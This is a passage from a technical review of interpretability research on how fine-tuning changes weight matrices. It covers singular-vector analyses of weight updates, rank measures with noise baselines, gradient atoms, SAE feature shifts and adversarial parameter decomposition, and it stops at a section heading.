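Zhong and Raghunathan used the same directions to audit three released chat models: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each model on the same million chat transcripts. For every direction, GPT-5.1 wrote a single summary of at most ten words covering the ten transcripts with the highest cosine and the ten with the lowest.

Some of the summaries reflected real differences between the models. Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

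The number of directions is only a rough guide to behaviour, though. OLMo used emoji four times as often as Llama but had half as many emoji directions. It had no directions for politics, which made up 2–4% of the samples from its training data, but three for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, a subject that made up about 0.1%. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that training on a subject may not change behaviour. For example, OLMo's training data included many maths problems, but the model stayed poor at maths.

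Many of the directions don't look monosemantic. Depending on the model, 47% to 67% of the summaries contain the word "multilingual", which may mean only that the transcripts had little in common. Each summary also covers both ends of a direction, so a direction with one clear meaning at each end could still get a vague summary.

In *From Weights to Concepts*, researchers found clearer themes in image models. They fine-tuned CLIP to distinguish types of flowers, pets or birds, and decomposed ΔW for the attention heads' OV matrices. They expressed each singular vector as a combination of a few phrases, and a language model judged most of the phrases relevant to the new task. For the model trained on flowers, the phrases included "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower". The singular vectors of the full matrices hardly changed during training, so comparing them before and after would have revealed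 little.

Like the word lists from GPT-2, this is better evidence for the subspace than for the individual singular vectors, because any direction in the subspace might have a description related to flowers.

In *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a much larger change in the singular vectors of W. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions. The largest singular values grew, and their singular vectors became nearly perpendicular to the original ones. The remaining values and vectors changed little. They conclude that fine-tuning puts new knowledge into a few new directions.

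However, they compared only singular vectors of the same rank, so two vectors that had swapped places would look completely new. A genuinely new direction at the top would normally push the old vectors down one place, and the later vectors would then no longer match either. Reordering among the top few is therefore a plausible alternative explanation. Comparing whole subspaces, as the CLIP study did, would help distinguish reordering from new directions.

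### One rank-one term per matrix

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They let each matrix change by only a single rank-one term, which gave 448 terms across seven matrices in each of 64 layers. A term's reading and writing directions are, by definition, the only singular vectors of that matrix's ΔW.

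| Benchmark | Before | Rank-one terms | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

Rank-one corrections can therefore hold most of what this fine-tuning taught. (The AIME figures come from only 30 problems, so the gap between 50% and 60% is three problems.)

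The individual terms are much less monosemantic. A language model read the passages where each term was most active and rated 22% of them as cleanly monosemantic, about the same share as for the model's ordinary MLP neurons. One term responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. Another responded to single-letter variables in maths.

Ward and colleagues then trained an SAE on all 448 activities together. About 2,000 of its features were ever active, and 62% of these were cleanly monosemantic by the same rating method. One feature fired on "is" when it meant "equals", and another on the formula for the volume of a sphere.

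This counts against the simplest version of the correction claim, in which each concept has its own rank-one term, since the clearest concepts were patterns of activity across terms rather than individual terms. But the comparison is somewhat biased against individual terms, because each matrix was allowed only one and unrelated changes had to share it. With a higher rank, those changes might separate. The ratings also used only the 64 passages that most strongly activated each term or feature, which can make either look more specific to one concept than it is.

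It is also unclear whether the terms do what their labels suggest. Steering the model along their directions had little noticeable effect until the steering strength was more than 50 times the normal activity, and then the model tended to backtrack, for example by writing "Wait". Removing whole groups of terms gave clearer results. The model still outperformed the original without the attention terms, but it did poorly on all three benchmarks without the MLP terms. The best evidence for alignment concerns attention heads, which mattered less here than the MLPs.

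### How low-rank ordinary updates are

In ordinary fine-tuning, small random changes are enough to give ΔW full rank, so researchers use softer measures, which can disagree widely. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compares five of them. Let pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σⱼσⱼ² be the share of the update's squared length that lies in its i-th singular term. For a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1, the measures give:

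| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest | 100 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ/Σⱼσⱼ | 88 |
| Energy rank | Number of terms needed for 90% of the squared length | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σ pᵢ² | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | 1/p₁ | 2.0 |

These results are all correct. They differ because the matrix has one strong term and many weak ones, and the measures give different weights to the weak ones.

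Altaf cites one earlier study in which full fine-tuning updates needed 10 to 100 times the usual rank of LoRA to hold 90% of their squared length, and another in which reinforcement learning and preference tuning gave updates with over 99% of full rank. Such numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what pure noise would give. As a noise baseline, Altaf used the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B after fine-tuning on different kinds of text, with the three rank measures as fractions of the maximum:

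| Matrix | Threshold count | Energy rank | Stable rank | Share in the top term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions | 0.973 | 0.541 | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| Update from Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.531 | 0.093 | 4.0% |
| Update from Python code | 0.975 | 0.543 | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| Update from scrambled Wikipedia | 0.941 | 0.440 | 0.042 | 9.0% |
| Weights before fine-tuning | 0.976 | 0.590 | 0.178 | 2.2% |
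| Noise | 0.996 | 0.716 | 0.436 | 0.6% |

The updates are almost indistinguishable from noise by the threshold count, but their stable rank is less than a quarter of noise's. They have a few unusually strong terms on top of a long tail. The same pattern appeared in 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. Real updates are not low-rank in the sense that a few terms make up most of them. Even the top term of the instruction update holds only 4.2% of its squared length.

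A strong top term is also not evidence that the model has learned a concept. The scrambled text kept the words of each Wikipedia article but randomised their order, so a model could learn little from it beyond word frequencies. It still produced the most concentrated update. In a second model, SmolLM2-360M, a single term accounted for 21% of the squared length of that update.

Preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, gave a similar result. With real preferences, the update had a stable rank of 0.053. When Altaf swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs, the model learned no preference, but the stable rank barely changed, at 0.055. These controls fit Demir and Doğan's theory, in which training builds strong rank-one terms unrelated to the task.

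The difference between two unrelated models can have nearly the same stable rank as a fine-tuning update. Altaf found that the main published version of the OLMo 2 1B base model was not the one its developers had fine-tuned. Subtracting this wrong base from the fine-tuned model gave a stable rank of 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the right base.

The singular vectors of a fine-tuning update matter more than its singular values. Altaf took the update that turned the base version of Qwen3-0.6B into a chat model, kept its singular values, and replaced its singular vectors with random ones. Adding this altered update to the base model cut its accuracy on school maths problems from 59.5% to 5.8%. The chat model, which has the original update, scored 64.5%.

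But the directions were only partly reproducible. Altaf compared the subspaces spanned by the top 16 left singular vectors of different updates, on a scale where 1 means identical and random subspaces score 0.02–0.04:

| Model | Same kind of data, different seed and sample | Different kinds of data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.26–0.32 | 0.20–0.22 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.34–0.51 | 0.12–0.13 |

In Qwen, much of the overlap seems to come from the model or the training method, since it remains when the data are completely different. If each concept had its own strong singular vector in ΔW, runs that teach nearly the same thing should overlap more than they do. But the comparison is coarse and could miss a few vectors that recur exactly while the rest change.

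Rounding can also distort the rank of an update. Released models usually store each weight with only 8 significant bits, so small changes either disappear or turn into rounding errors, which add many small singular values. In the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, 52% of the entries of ΔW are exactly zero, and only 3% of its singular values are larger than rounding alone could produce. In such cases, a measured rank close to full may mostly reflect rounding.

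### What the strongest terms do

A singular term can make up little of an update's squared length and still account for most of its effect. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), Cai, Cao and colleagues tested this for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. They kept only the top singular term of each matrix's ΔW, scaled it up to the length of the whole update, and added it to the original model. On average, this recovered about 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance.

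The 99% figure exaggerates the result because it measures the share of the trained model's total accuracy, not the share of the gain from training. If training raised a model's accuracy from 90% to 95%, the untrained model would already score about 95% on this measure. An experiment with a simple poker game is more convincing. The model won 3% of games early in training and 65% at the end, and the version with only the top terms won 62%.

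The scaling also makes a large difference, since a term with 4% of an update's squared length must be multiplied by five to match the length of the whole update. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), a follow-up study, uses the same scaling and reports that including more terms barely changes performance.

*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests updates to one group of modules in robot-control models, both with only the top singular terms and with those terms removed. On one benchmark, the model GR00T scored 62.4 before training and 81.6 with the full update to these modules. It scored 81.2 with only the top four singular terms of each update matrix and 65.2 with only the remaining terms.

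Cai and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, needed many more terms than just the strongest, and that its updates were 10 to 100 times larger. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Keeping only the top 1% of singular terms, again scaled up, preserved all the gains from on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on the model's own answers, but made a model with supervised fine-tuning much worse. The scaling may be part of the reason, since boosting a few terms to the length of a much larger update is a more drastic change.

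These results support describing some kinds of training as rank corrections, but they don't support the idea that each term represents one concept. Cai and colleagues also added other strong singular terms individually, and several improved reasoning substantially. They suggest that these terms all contribute to one shared pattern. If each term represented a separate concept, their effects should differ more.

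Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, give a better idea of what the strong terms contain. They trained two LoRA adapters with preference tuning, one mainly on problems that need a direct answer and the other mainly on problems that need several steps. They then split each matrix's update into its top 16 terms and the rest. The top terms caused nearly all the visible change in behaviour. When they combined the top terms from one adapter with the remaining terms from the other, the model behaved as it did with the adapter that supplied the top terms.

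The strong terms therefore seem to carry a general way of solving problems, which is much broader than a typical SAE feature. The weak terms did little by themselves but mattered during training. When Zhang and colleagues restricted learning to the top directions, the model improved less than it did with unrestricted training, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

### How SAE features change

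In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) measured how fine-tuning changes SAE features. Chopra fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: logical inference, school maths, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. Chopra then ran the activations from before and after fine-tuning through an SAE trained on the original model.

The activations barely seemed to move, but the SAE features changed a lot. The largest shift came from training on logical inference:

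| Layer | Cosine similarity of activations | Cosine similarity of SAE feature activities |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The two measurements are compatible because the raw cosine can stay close to 1 even when the features change completely. Suppose every activation consists of a constant part of length 10 and one feature of length 2, perpendicular to it. If fine-tuning replaces the feature with another of the same length, perpendicular to both, the cosine between the old and new activations is still 100/104, or 0.96. If an SAE puts the constant part into its offset b, however, the cosine between its old and new feature activities is zero.

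A low cosine between SAE activities can also be misleading, because a small change in the activations can push features across their thresholds. A noise baseline would help here too. One could add random vectors to the activations, matched in norm to the real changes, and measure how much the SAE activities change.

Chopra also compared SAE features with singular vectors, but computed the vectors from changes in activations rather than from ΔW. For each task and layer, Chopra subtracted the old activations from the new ones, stacked the differences for up to 2,000 tokens in a matrix, and computed its SVD. The top direction accounted for 68–89% of the variance in layer 7 but 17–33% in layer 22. Each direction reflects changes to all the earlier layers, so it can't be traced to one weight matrix.

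These directions aligned with SAE decoder directions. For most tasks and layers, at least ten features had an absolute cosine above 0.5 with the top direction. Among 262,144 random directions in the model's 1,152 dimensions, the one closest to the top direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.14 with it.

However, the top direction doesn't correspond to a single concept. At most four mutually perpendicular features can have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5 with the same direction, so the ten features must overlap. Automated labels often put the largest group of features in a category for content unrelated to the task, such as trivia about people and places. The top direction may simply be one that many features lie close to, as Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2.

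### Sparse components of gradients

The weight update shows only the total effect of training, but gradients can show what each training example contributed. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) looked for patterns that many examples share, using 5,000 instruction-response pairs and a Gemma-3 4B model fine-tuned with LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices of its attention layers.

Rosser computed one gradient per pair, covering all 2.2 million adapter weights. A compression step reduced each gradient to 6,800 numbers and rescaled them so that equal steps in any direction would change the loss by roughly the same amount. Without this rescaling, the few directions to which the loss is most sensitive would dominate. Sparse dictionary learning then approximated each compressed gradient ĝᵢ as

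ĝᵢ ≈ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ dⱼ,

where the dⱼ are 500 learned directions, called atoms, and most of the coefficients αᵢⱼ are zero.

The method resembles an SAE applied to gradients. It does not use the SVD, and its atoms don't have to be orthogonal. Each atom is a direction for changing all the adapters at once, like the gradient directions in Xu's modular arithmetic study, not a rank-one term in a single matrix. Interpretable atoms would show that gradients contain meaningful sparse parts, but not that the SVD can recover them.

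Rosser measured each atom's coherence by taking the 20 training pairs that used it most and averaging the cosine similarities between their original gradients. Only 5 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and only 43 were above 0.1. Rosser regards most of the others as noise or overly broad mixtures.

The five most coherent atoms represented types of task:

- short factual questions (0.725)
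- grammar correction (0.672)
- yes/no classification (0.647)
- simple arithmetic (0.643)
- sorting items into several categories (0.614)

None of them represented a subject such as science or history. This fits the theory of gradients, in which inputs that require the same change share a term. A question about chemistry and one about the French Revolution may both teach the model to give a short answer. The choice of data matters too, as Rosser acknowledges, since an instruction dataset varies mainly by task. Adapting the MLP layers as well might have revealed other patterns.

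Rosser then tested whether the atoms could steer the model, by converting five of them back into changes to the adapter weights and adding or subtracting these at five strengths. Each version of the model answered 100 questions. The table shows how often the behaviour occurred normally, and the highest and lowest rates across the ten versions:

| Behaviour | Coherence | Normal rate | Highest | Lowest |
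|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting with yes, no, true or false | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Writing a block of code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is strong evidence that this atom affects a specific behaviour. The reductions are less convincing, because a large enough change in almost any direction can damage a model so much that it stops writing tidy lists. At high strengths, the yes/no atom made the model incoherent. Picking the best of ten versions also favours large effects, and with 100 questions, differences of a few points could be chance.

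Coherence did not reliably predict how well an atom could steer the model. The atom for bulleted lists had one of the lowest coherence values of the five but the largest effect. Computing the SVD of the same 5,000 compressed gradients would be a simple way to compare SVD with sparse dictionaries. If the top singular vectors separated grammar correction from arithmetic as well as the atoms do, sparse dictionaries would offer little advantage for this data. If they mixed the tasks, that would suggest that even these broad patterns are not orthogonal enough for the SVD to find.

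## Rank-one decompositions that need not be orthogonal

A concept could correspond to a rank-one term of a weight matrix that is not one of the terms in its SVD. A matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one terms in infinitely many ways, and the SVD is the one whose reading directions are orthogonal to one another and whose writing directions are too. Parameter decomposition drops the orthogonality requirement and looks for terms of which only a few matter on any one input.

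Two features that are 60 degrees apart show the difference. Let a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and suppose a matrix W turns a₁ into e₁ and a₂ into e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. Then

W = e₁b₁ᵀ + e₂b₂ᵀ, with b₁ = (1, −0.58) and b₂ = (0, 1.15).

Each b is perpendicular to the other term's feature, so only the first term acts on an input that contains only a₁. In the SVD of the same matrix, both terms act on this input. They produce ½(e₁ + e₂) and ½(e₁ − e₂), and the e₂ parts cancel.

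The reading direction b₁ is 30 degrees from a₁ because it must be orthogonal to a₂. It is therefore best compared with an SAE's encoder direction.

When there are more features than dimensions, the reading directions cannot all be orthogonal to every feature except their own. The number of useful rank-one terms in a matrix can still exceed its rank, as long as the rest of the model works despite the interference between them.

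### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes the two methods that started this line of work. Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits all of a model's weights into vectors that add up to the original weights, and keeps only the few with the strongest attributions on each example. Each vector is as large as the whole model, so the method takes a lot of computation. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) instead splits each weight matrix into rank-one terms and trains a second network to predict which terms are needed for each input.

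Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended SPD to a complete language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each matrix as

W = Σᵢ UᵢVᵢᵀ + Δ.

Each term UᵢVᵢᵀ is a subcomponent that reads along Vᵢ and writes along Uᵢ. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and the faithfulness part of the training loss keeps Δ small by penalizing its squared entries.

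For minimality, a second network uses the model's activations to compute a causal importance gᵢ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at every token. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent is necessary at that token, and 0 means that removing it should have no effect. The loss includes the sum of gᵢᵖ over all subcomponents. The power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the penalty gets closer to a count of the important subcomponents.

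The importances have to pass an ablation test, in which VPD removes parts of the model and checks its output. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by

mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ,

where rᵢ lies between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with gᵢ = 1 always stays in full, while one with gᵢ = 0 can be absent, present or anything in between. The loss measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. In one version of the test, the rᵢ are random. In the adversarial version, an optimiser adjusts them to make the predictions as wrong as possible, taking three steps for every step of the main training.

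Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme example to explain why the test needs to cover all combinations. One could build a separate low-rank component for every training text that gives the right output on that text, and declare all the others unimportant there. Keeping only the important component would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly, although the components would have nothing to do with how the model works. Switching some of the unimportant ones back on would reveal the problem by ruining the output.

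The adversary matters in practice too. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", Bushnaq and colleagues' test model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When they searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction without an adversary, they found six that raised the probability to 0.895. But an adversary that could partly remove the other subcomponents brought it below 0.0005. When they searched with the adversary, they kept 150. They expect the same problem in most work that uses trained masks to find small subnetworks. Ahmad and colleagues trained such masks over the singular directions of GPT-2 Small, so the tasks they studied may depend on many more singular directions than the masks kept.

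The last part of the loss encourages simplicity. Two unrelated mechanisms can share one rank-one term, and the minimality penalty does not favor separating them. VPD therefore adds s log₂(1 + s) for each subcomponent, where s is the sum of its gᵢᵖ over a batch of text. A subcomponent that is fully important on eight tokens adds 25.4 to the loss, while two that are each fully important on four tokens add only 18.6 in total. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen subcomponents that served two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input's component along Vᵢ was positive or negative. Singular vectors have the same problem, as with the inhibition signals in GPT-2, but the SVD cannot separate the two meanings.

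### Results on a small language model

The test model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 were important at each token. The table shows how well the subcomponents predict text without Δ. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

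| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with nonzero importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The important subcomponents therefore produce a working language model, but a clearly worse one.

The main alternatives to VPD are transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. A per-layer transcoder replaces one layer, while the features of a cross-layer transcoder also write to later layers. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did at the same sparsity. This held whether they measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per layer or active parameters.

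That comparison favours VPD, because its training optimises the model's final output while transcoders normally learn to match each layer's output. When both kinds of method optimised the final output, VPD lost its overall lead. However, the transcoders did well only under the conditions of their training. Some had learned with inputs from the original model, and others with inputs that already contained errors from earlier replaced layers:

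| Method | Loss increase with familiar inputs | Loss increase with the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders, inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors. VPD's subcomponents are parts of the original matrices, and training had already tested them with many combinations of other parts missing.

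The interpretability test gave a language model several passages on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and the model had to pick the odd one out. Subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features and better than features of transcoders that optimise the final output. But subcomponents scored much lower unless causal importances below 0.1 were ignored.

VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. As the number of available subcomponents grew eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas in transcoders the number in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. The VPD range uses a stricter definition of use than the figure of 9,972.

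A second test of splitting is less convincing. It counted how many units in a small dictionary had more than one match in a large one, with a match defined as a cosine above 0.5 between writing directions. The result was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But subcomponents from different VPD runs are often not similar enough to match at all, so few could have two matches. The table shows the average cosine between each unit and its closest counterpart in a run with a different seed:

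| Directions compared | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| VPD, reading | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole rank-one terms | 0.28 |
| Untrained VPD, reading or writing | 0.13 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Per-layer transcoders, ordinary training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, ordinary training | 0.61 |

The cosine between two rank-one terms is the cosine between their reading directions multiplied by the cosine between their writing directions, which is why the figure for whole terms is so low. By this measure, ordinary transcoders are much more consistent than VPD.

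### Are the subcomponents singular terms?

Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD to an SVD that can have more terms than the matrix's rank and chooses them by their effects on the rest of the model. In their test model, however, the 24 matrices have up to 768 singular terms each, or 18,432 in total, nearly twice the number of subcomponents in use. The query matrix in the second attention layer has only 15 subcomponents in use. The limit on the number of singular vectors therefore does not explain why subcomponents and singular terms would differ in such a matrix.

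The variation between seeds is better evidence that subcomponents differ from singular vectors. A typical subcomponent's reading direction is about 60 degrees from its closest counterpart in another run. At least one of the two must therefore be 30 degrees or more from any given singular vector, as with unstable SAE features.

In the attention layers, too, some query subcomponents each interact with two key subcomponents, a pattern the SVD can't represent with separate terms. One query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with a key subcomponent for "it" and another mainly for "there" and "here", which helps the model recognise phrases like "it is" and "there are". Another query subcomponent is active on almost every token, and interacts with one key subcomponent that directs attention to recent tokens and another that directs it to punctuation. In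 the SVD of a QK matrix, a query feature with two partners would get a single key direction that mixes them, as in the toy attention head. Most of these subcomponents also span several heads, while studies of singular vectors usually decompose each head separately.

Christensen and Smith compared SPD with the SVD on a toy transformer with two attention layers. The model's task was to find an earlier copy of the last token and repeat the token that had followed it. SPD used a single subcomponent in five of the six query, key and value matrices, and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of the token to repeat. Reproducing the model's output took more singular terms than SPD subcomponents, which shows that the SVD is not the most compact description even of a very simple model. This is not surprising, because SPD is trained to use few terms, while the singular terms depend only on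 the weights.

### Editing what a term reads and writes

If a subcomponent links one thing to another, changing its writing direction should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its writing direction with one that raises the score of "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

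The hand edit worked, but a LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects at a similar success rate. An adapter trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby tokens but more on text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this case because the model had a few subcomponents used only for emoticons.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) made a more demanding edit in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their method decomposes only the parts of a model that process chosen inputs, and leaves everything else in Δ. They applied it to a 12-layer transformer with two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". In two matrices, they swapped the writing directions of a subcomponent specific to the numpy line and one specific to the pandas line. The model then completed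 the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. Training had not optimised the subcomponents for such a swap, so this is good evidence that a rank-one term can carry a specific learned association.

The association was spread over several terms, however. The decomposition found 248 subcomponents for these two lines, and the swap changed four of them. Christensen and Smith found something similar when they applied SPD to GPT-2 Small, using two sentences about the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. Suppressing rank-one directions in the first MLP layer made the model less likely to name the right sport. For Bryant, suppressing one direction for the first name and another for the surname worked best. After the edit for Woods, the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. The suppressed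 term therefore seems to hold a link from the athlete to the sport rather than the concept of either.

These experiments don't test the correction claim, because they decompose the finished weights W without comparing them with earlier weights. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to the weight change from fine-tuning, or expressing gradients in terms of existing subcomponents to see what the model learns at each training step.

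In 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey introduced local loss landscape decomposition, a related method that works from gradients. As Christensen and Smith explain, it computes the gradient of a measure of difference between outputs for each example, then rebuilds these gradients from a few directions in the space of all weights. Rosser's gradient atoms are similar but come from gradients of the training loss. The directions found by local loss landscape decomposition can have a rank above one within a matrix. They also describe which weight changes would affect the trained model's output, which may differ from the changes that training made.

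### Rank-one writes to a recurrent state

Some recurrent language models, such as Gated DeltaNet, keep a matrix as memory instead of attending to every earlier token, and each token adds a known rank-one term kvᵀ to that matrix. These updates happen while the model runs and do not change its weights. Because the terms are known, researchers can compare them with the terms that a sparse dictionary finds, a test that ordinary training does not allow.

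*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trained SAEs on this memory matrix. Each dictionary entry, or atom, is a rank-one matrix, so it can replace one of the model's writes. For one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, 316 of 2,048 atoms were active on held-out text. Of these, 222 had some similarity to the model's writes, with a mean cosine of 0.26, and the other 94 had much less.

Young then replaced single writes with the most active atom and measured how much the model's final predictions changed. Across three layers, using the atom changed the predictions less than deleting the write did in 92.4% of 4,851 cases. In the middle layer of the three, the median change was 0.40 with the atom, 1.09 with deletion and 2.02 with a random atom of the same strength. Comparison with deletion is a fairly weak test, though, because any matrix that resembles a typical write might pass it.

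Similarity to the model's writes made little difference in this test. The more similar atoms beat deletion 91.4% of the time and the others 89.0%, a gap that could be due to chance. But one of the dissimilar atoms failed badly when Young scaled it up to the size of the model's writes, so direction matters more when an atom is strong. A low cosine with a true rank-one correction therefore doesn't show that an atom is useless, and a useful atom may not have found the correction.

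Giving the atoms the right shape did not make them stable across seeds either. Different seeds produced similar numbers of atoms in each group, but fewer than 1% of individual atoms had a match with a cosine above 0.9. The median similarity of the better-aligned group fell from 0.262 in the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 0.085 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In a simpler DeltaNet model, this median reached 0.997 at one sparsity setting, but at a stricter setting no atoms fell into the better-aligned group. Near-perfect recovery of rank-one corrections is possible, but it depends heavily on the model and the SAE.

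### Do features reflect the data or the model?

An SAE is trained only on activations, so its features may reflect patterns in the text more than anything the model has learned to do. Text has its own sparse structure, and Heap and colleagues found that even random weights pass some of it on to the activations. An SAE can also find a direction that no later layer uses. Vigouroux and Sharkey repeat Chughtai and Bushnaq's 2025 concern that activation-based methods may miss structure in the weights that affects the output. Bushnaq and colleagues add that transcoders replace part of the model with a wider network of a different form, which can compute things the original could not. Subcomponents avoid this problem because every combination of them is a possible setting of the model's own weights.

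Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) reply in *Weights Read and Write Features* that weights alone do not determine how to divide a matrix. Many sets of rank-one terms have the same sum, and only the activations show which set corresponds to something the model does. In the two-feature example, the reason to prefer b₁ and b₂ to the singular vectors is that the inputs contain a₁ and a₂, which W alone does not show.

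VPD also depends on data, since its importances come from activations and its losses are averages over text. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran an ordinary parameter decomposition on the two Python lines alone, and the subcomponents reproduced the right completions. But removing them disrupted the model on unrelated text, because the two lines were too narrow a dataset to determine most of each subcomponent's direction. Since data influences both kinds of method, the stronger argument for parameter decomposition is that it tests its terms inside the model.

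Cao and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their method learns SAE-like features of the residual stream and gives each one a rank-one term, which is switched on only when the feature is active. Training minimises the error in rebuilding the activations together with the error in the matrix's output:

ŷ = Σᵢ gᵢ(vᵢ · x)uᵢ, where gᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise.

A transcoder is a special case in which one direction both detects the feature and serves as the term's reading direction. The method links each feature to a rank-one term, much as the correction claim does but without orthogonality. But training imposes this link, so finding it in the result is not evidence that the model contains it. Cao and colleagues leave out the requirement that the terms add up to W, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their terms therefore approximate what the matrix does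 on typical inputs and need not be parts of the matrix.

### Scale, cost and the choice of objective

So far, VPD has fully decomposed only small models. Cao and colleagues tested it on single matrices in larger models, where it did poorly. In an MLP matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a language model picked out the passage that didn't belong for only 20% of VPD's terms, no better than chance, compared with 62% for their own method. Adding an error term for the matrix's own output improved VPD. These results may understate how well VPD can work, because Bushnaq and colleagues warn that several of its settings need extensive tuning for each new model.

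VPD takes a lot of compute even for a small model. It processed about 13 billion tokens to decompose the 67-million-parameter model, with several passes through the model at each step. Based on its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being decomposed.

Targeting the decomposition at chosen texts can greatly reduce the computation it needs. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed what the same model uses for CSS, the language that sets the style of web pages, with about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. They found 1,638 subcomponents, which together behaved much like the original model on CSS but failed on other languages. Subcomponents from a targeted run describe only the part of the activation space that the chosen texts cover, so they can differ from those of a full decomposition.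 The method may also find only some of the redundant ways a model does the same job.

The right strength for the adversary is also unclear. After 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, the KL divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, but after 320 steps it was 40. Removing the right combination of subcomponents that VPD labels unimportant can therefore still severely change the output. But complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. Each inactive mechanism adds a little interference, which normally cancels out, and an adversary can choose to remove just the mechanisms whose interference has one sign, so that the rest no longer cancels. Bushnaq and colleagues have no principled rule for how strong to make the adversary, and no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

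They also doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, and suggest there may be a space of equally good ones. If so, a concept could correspond to a different rank-one term in each decomposition, and the weights alone would not determine which term to assign to it.

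## What would show that a feature encodes a rank correction

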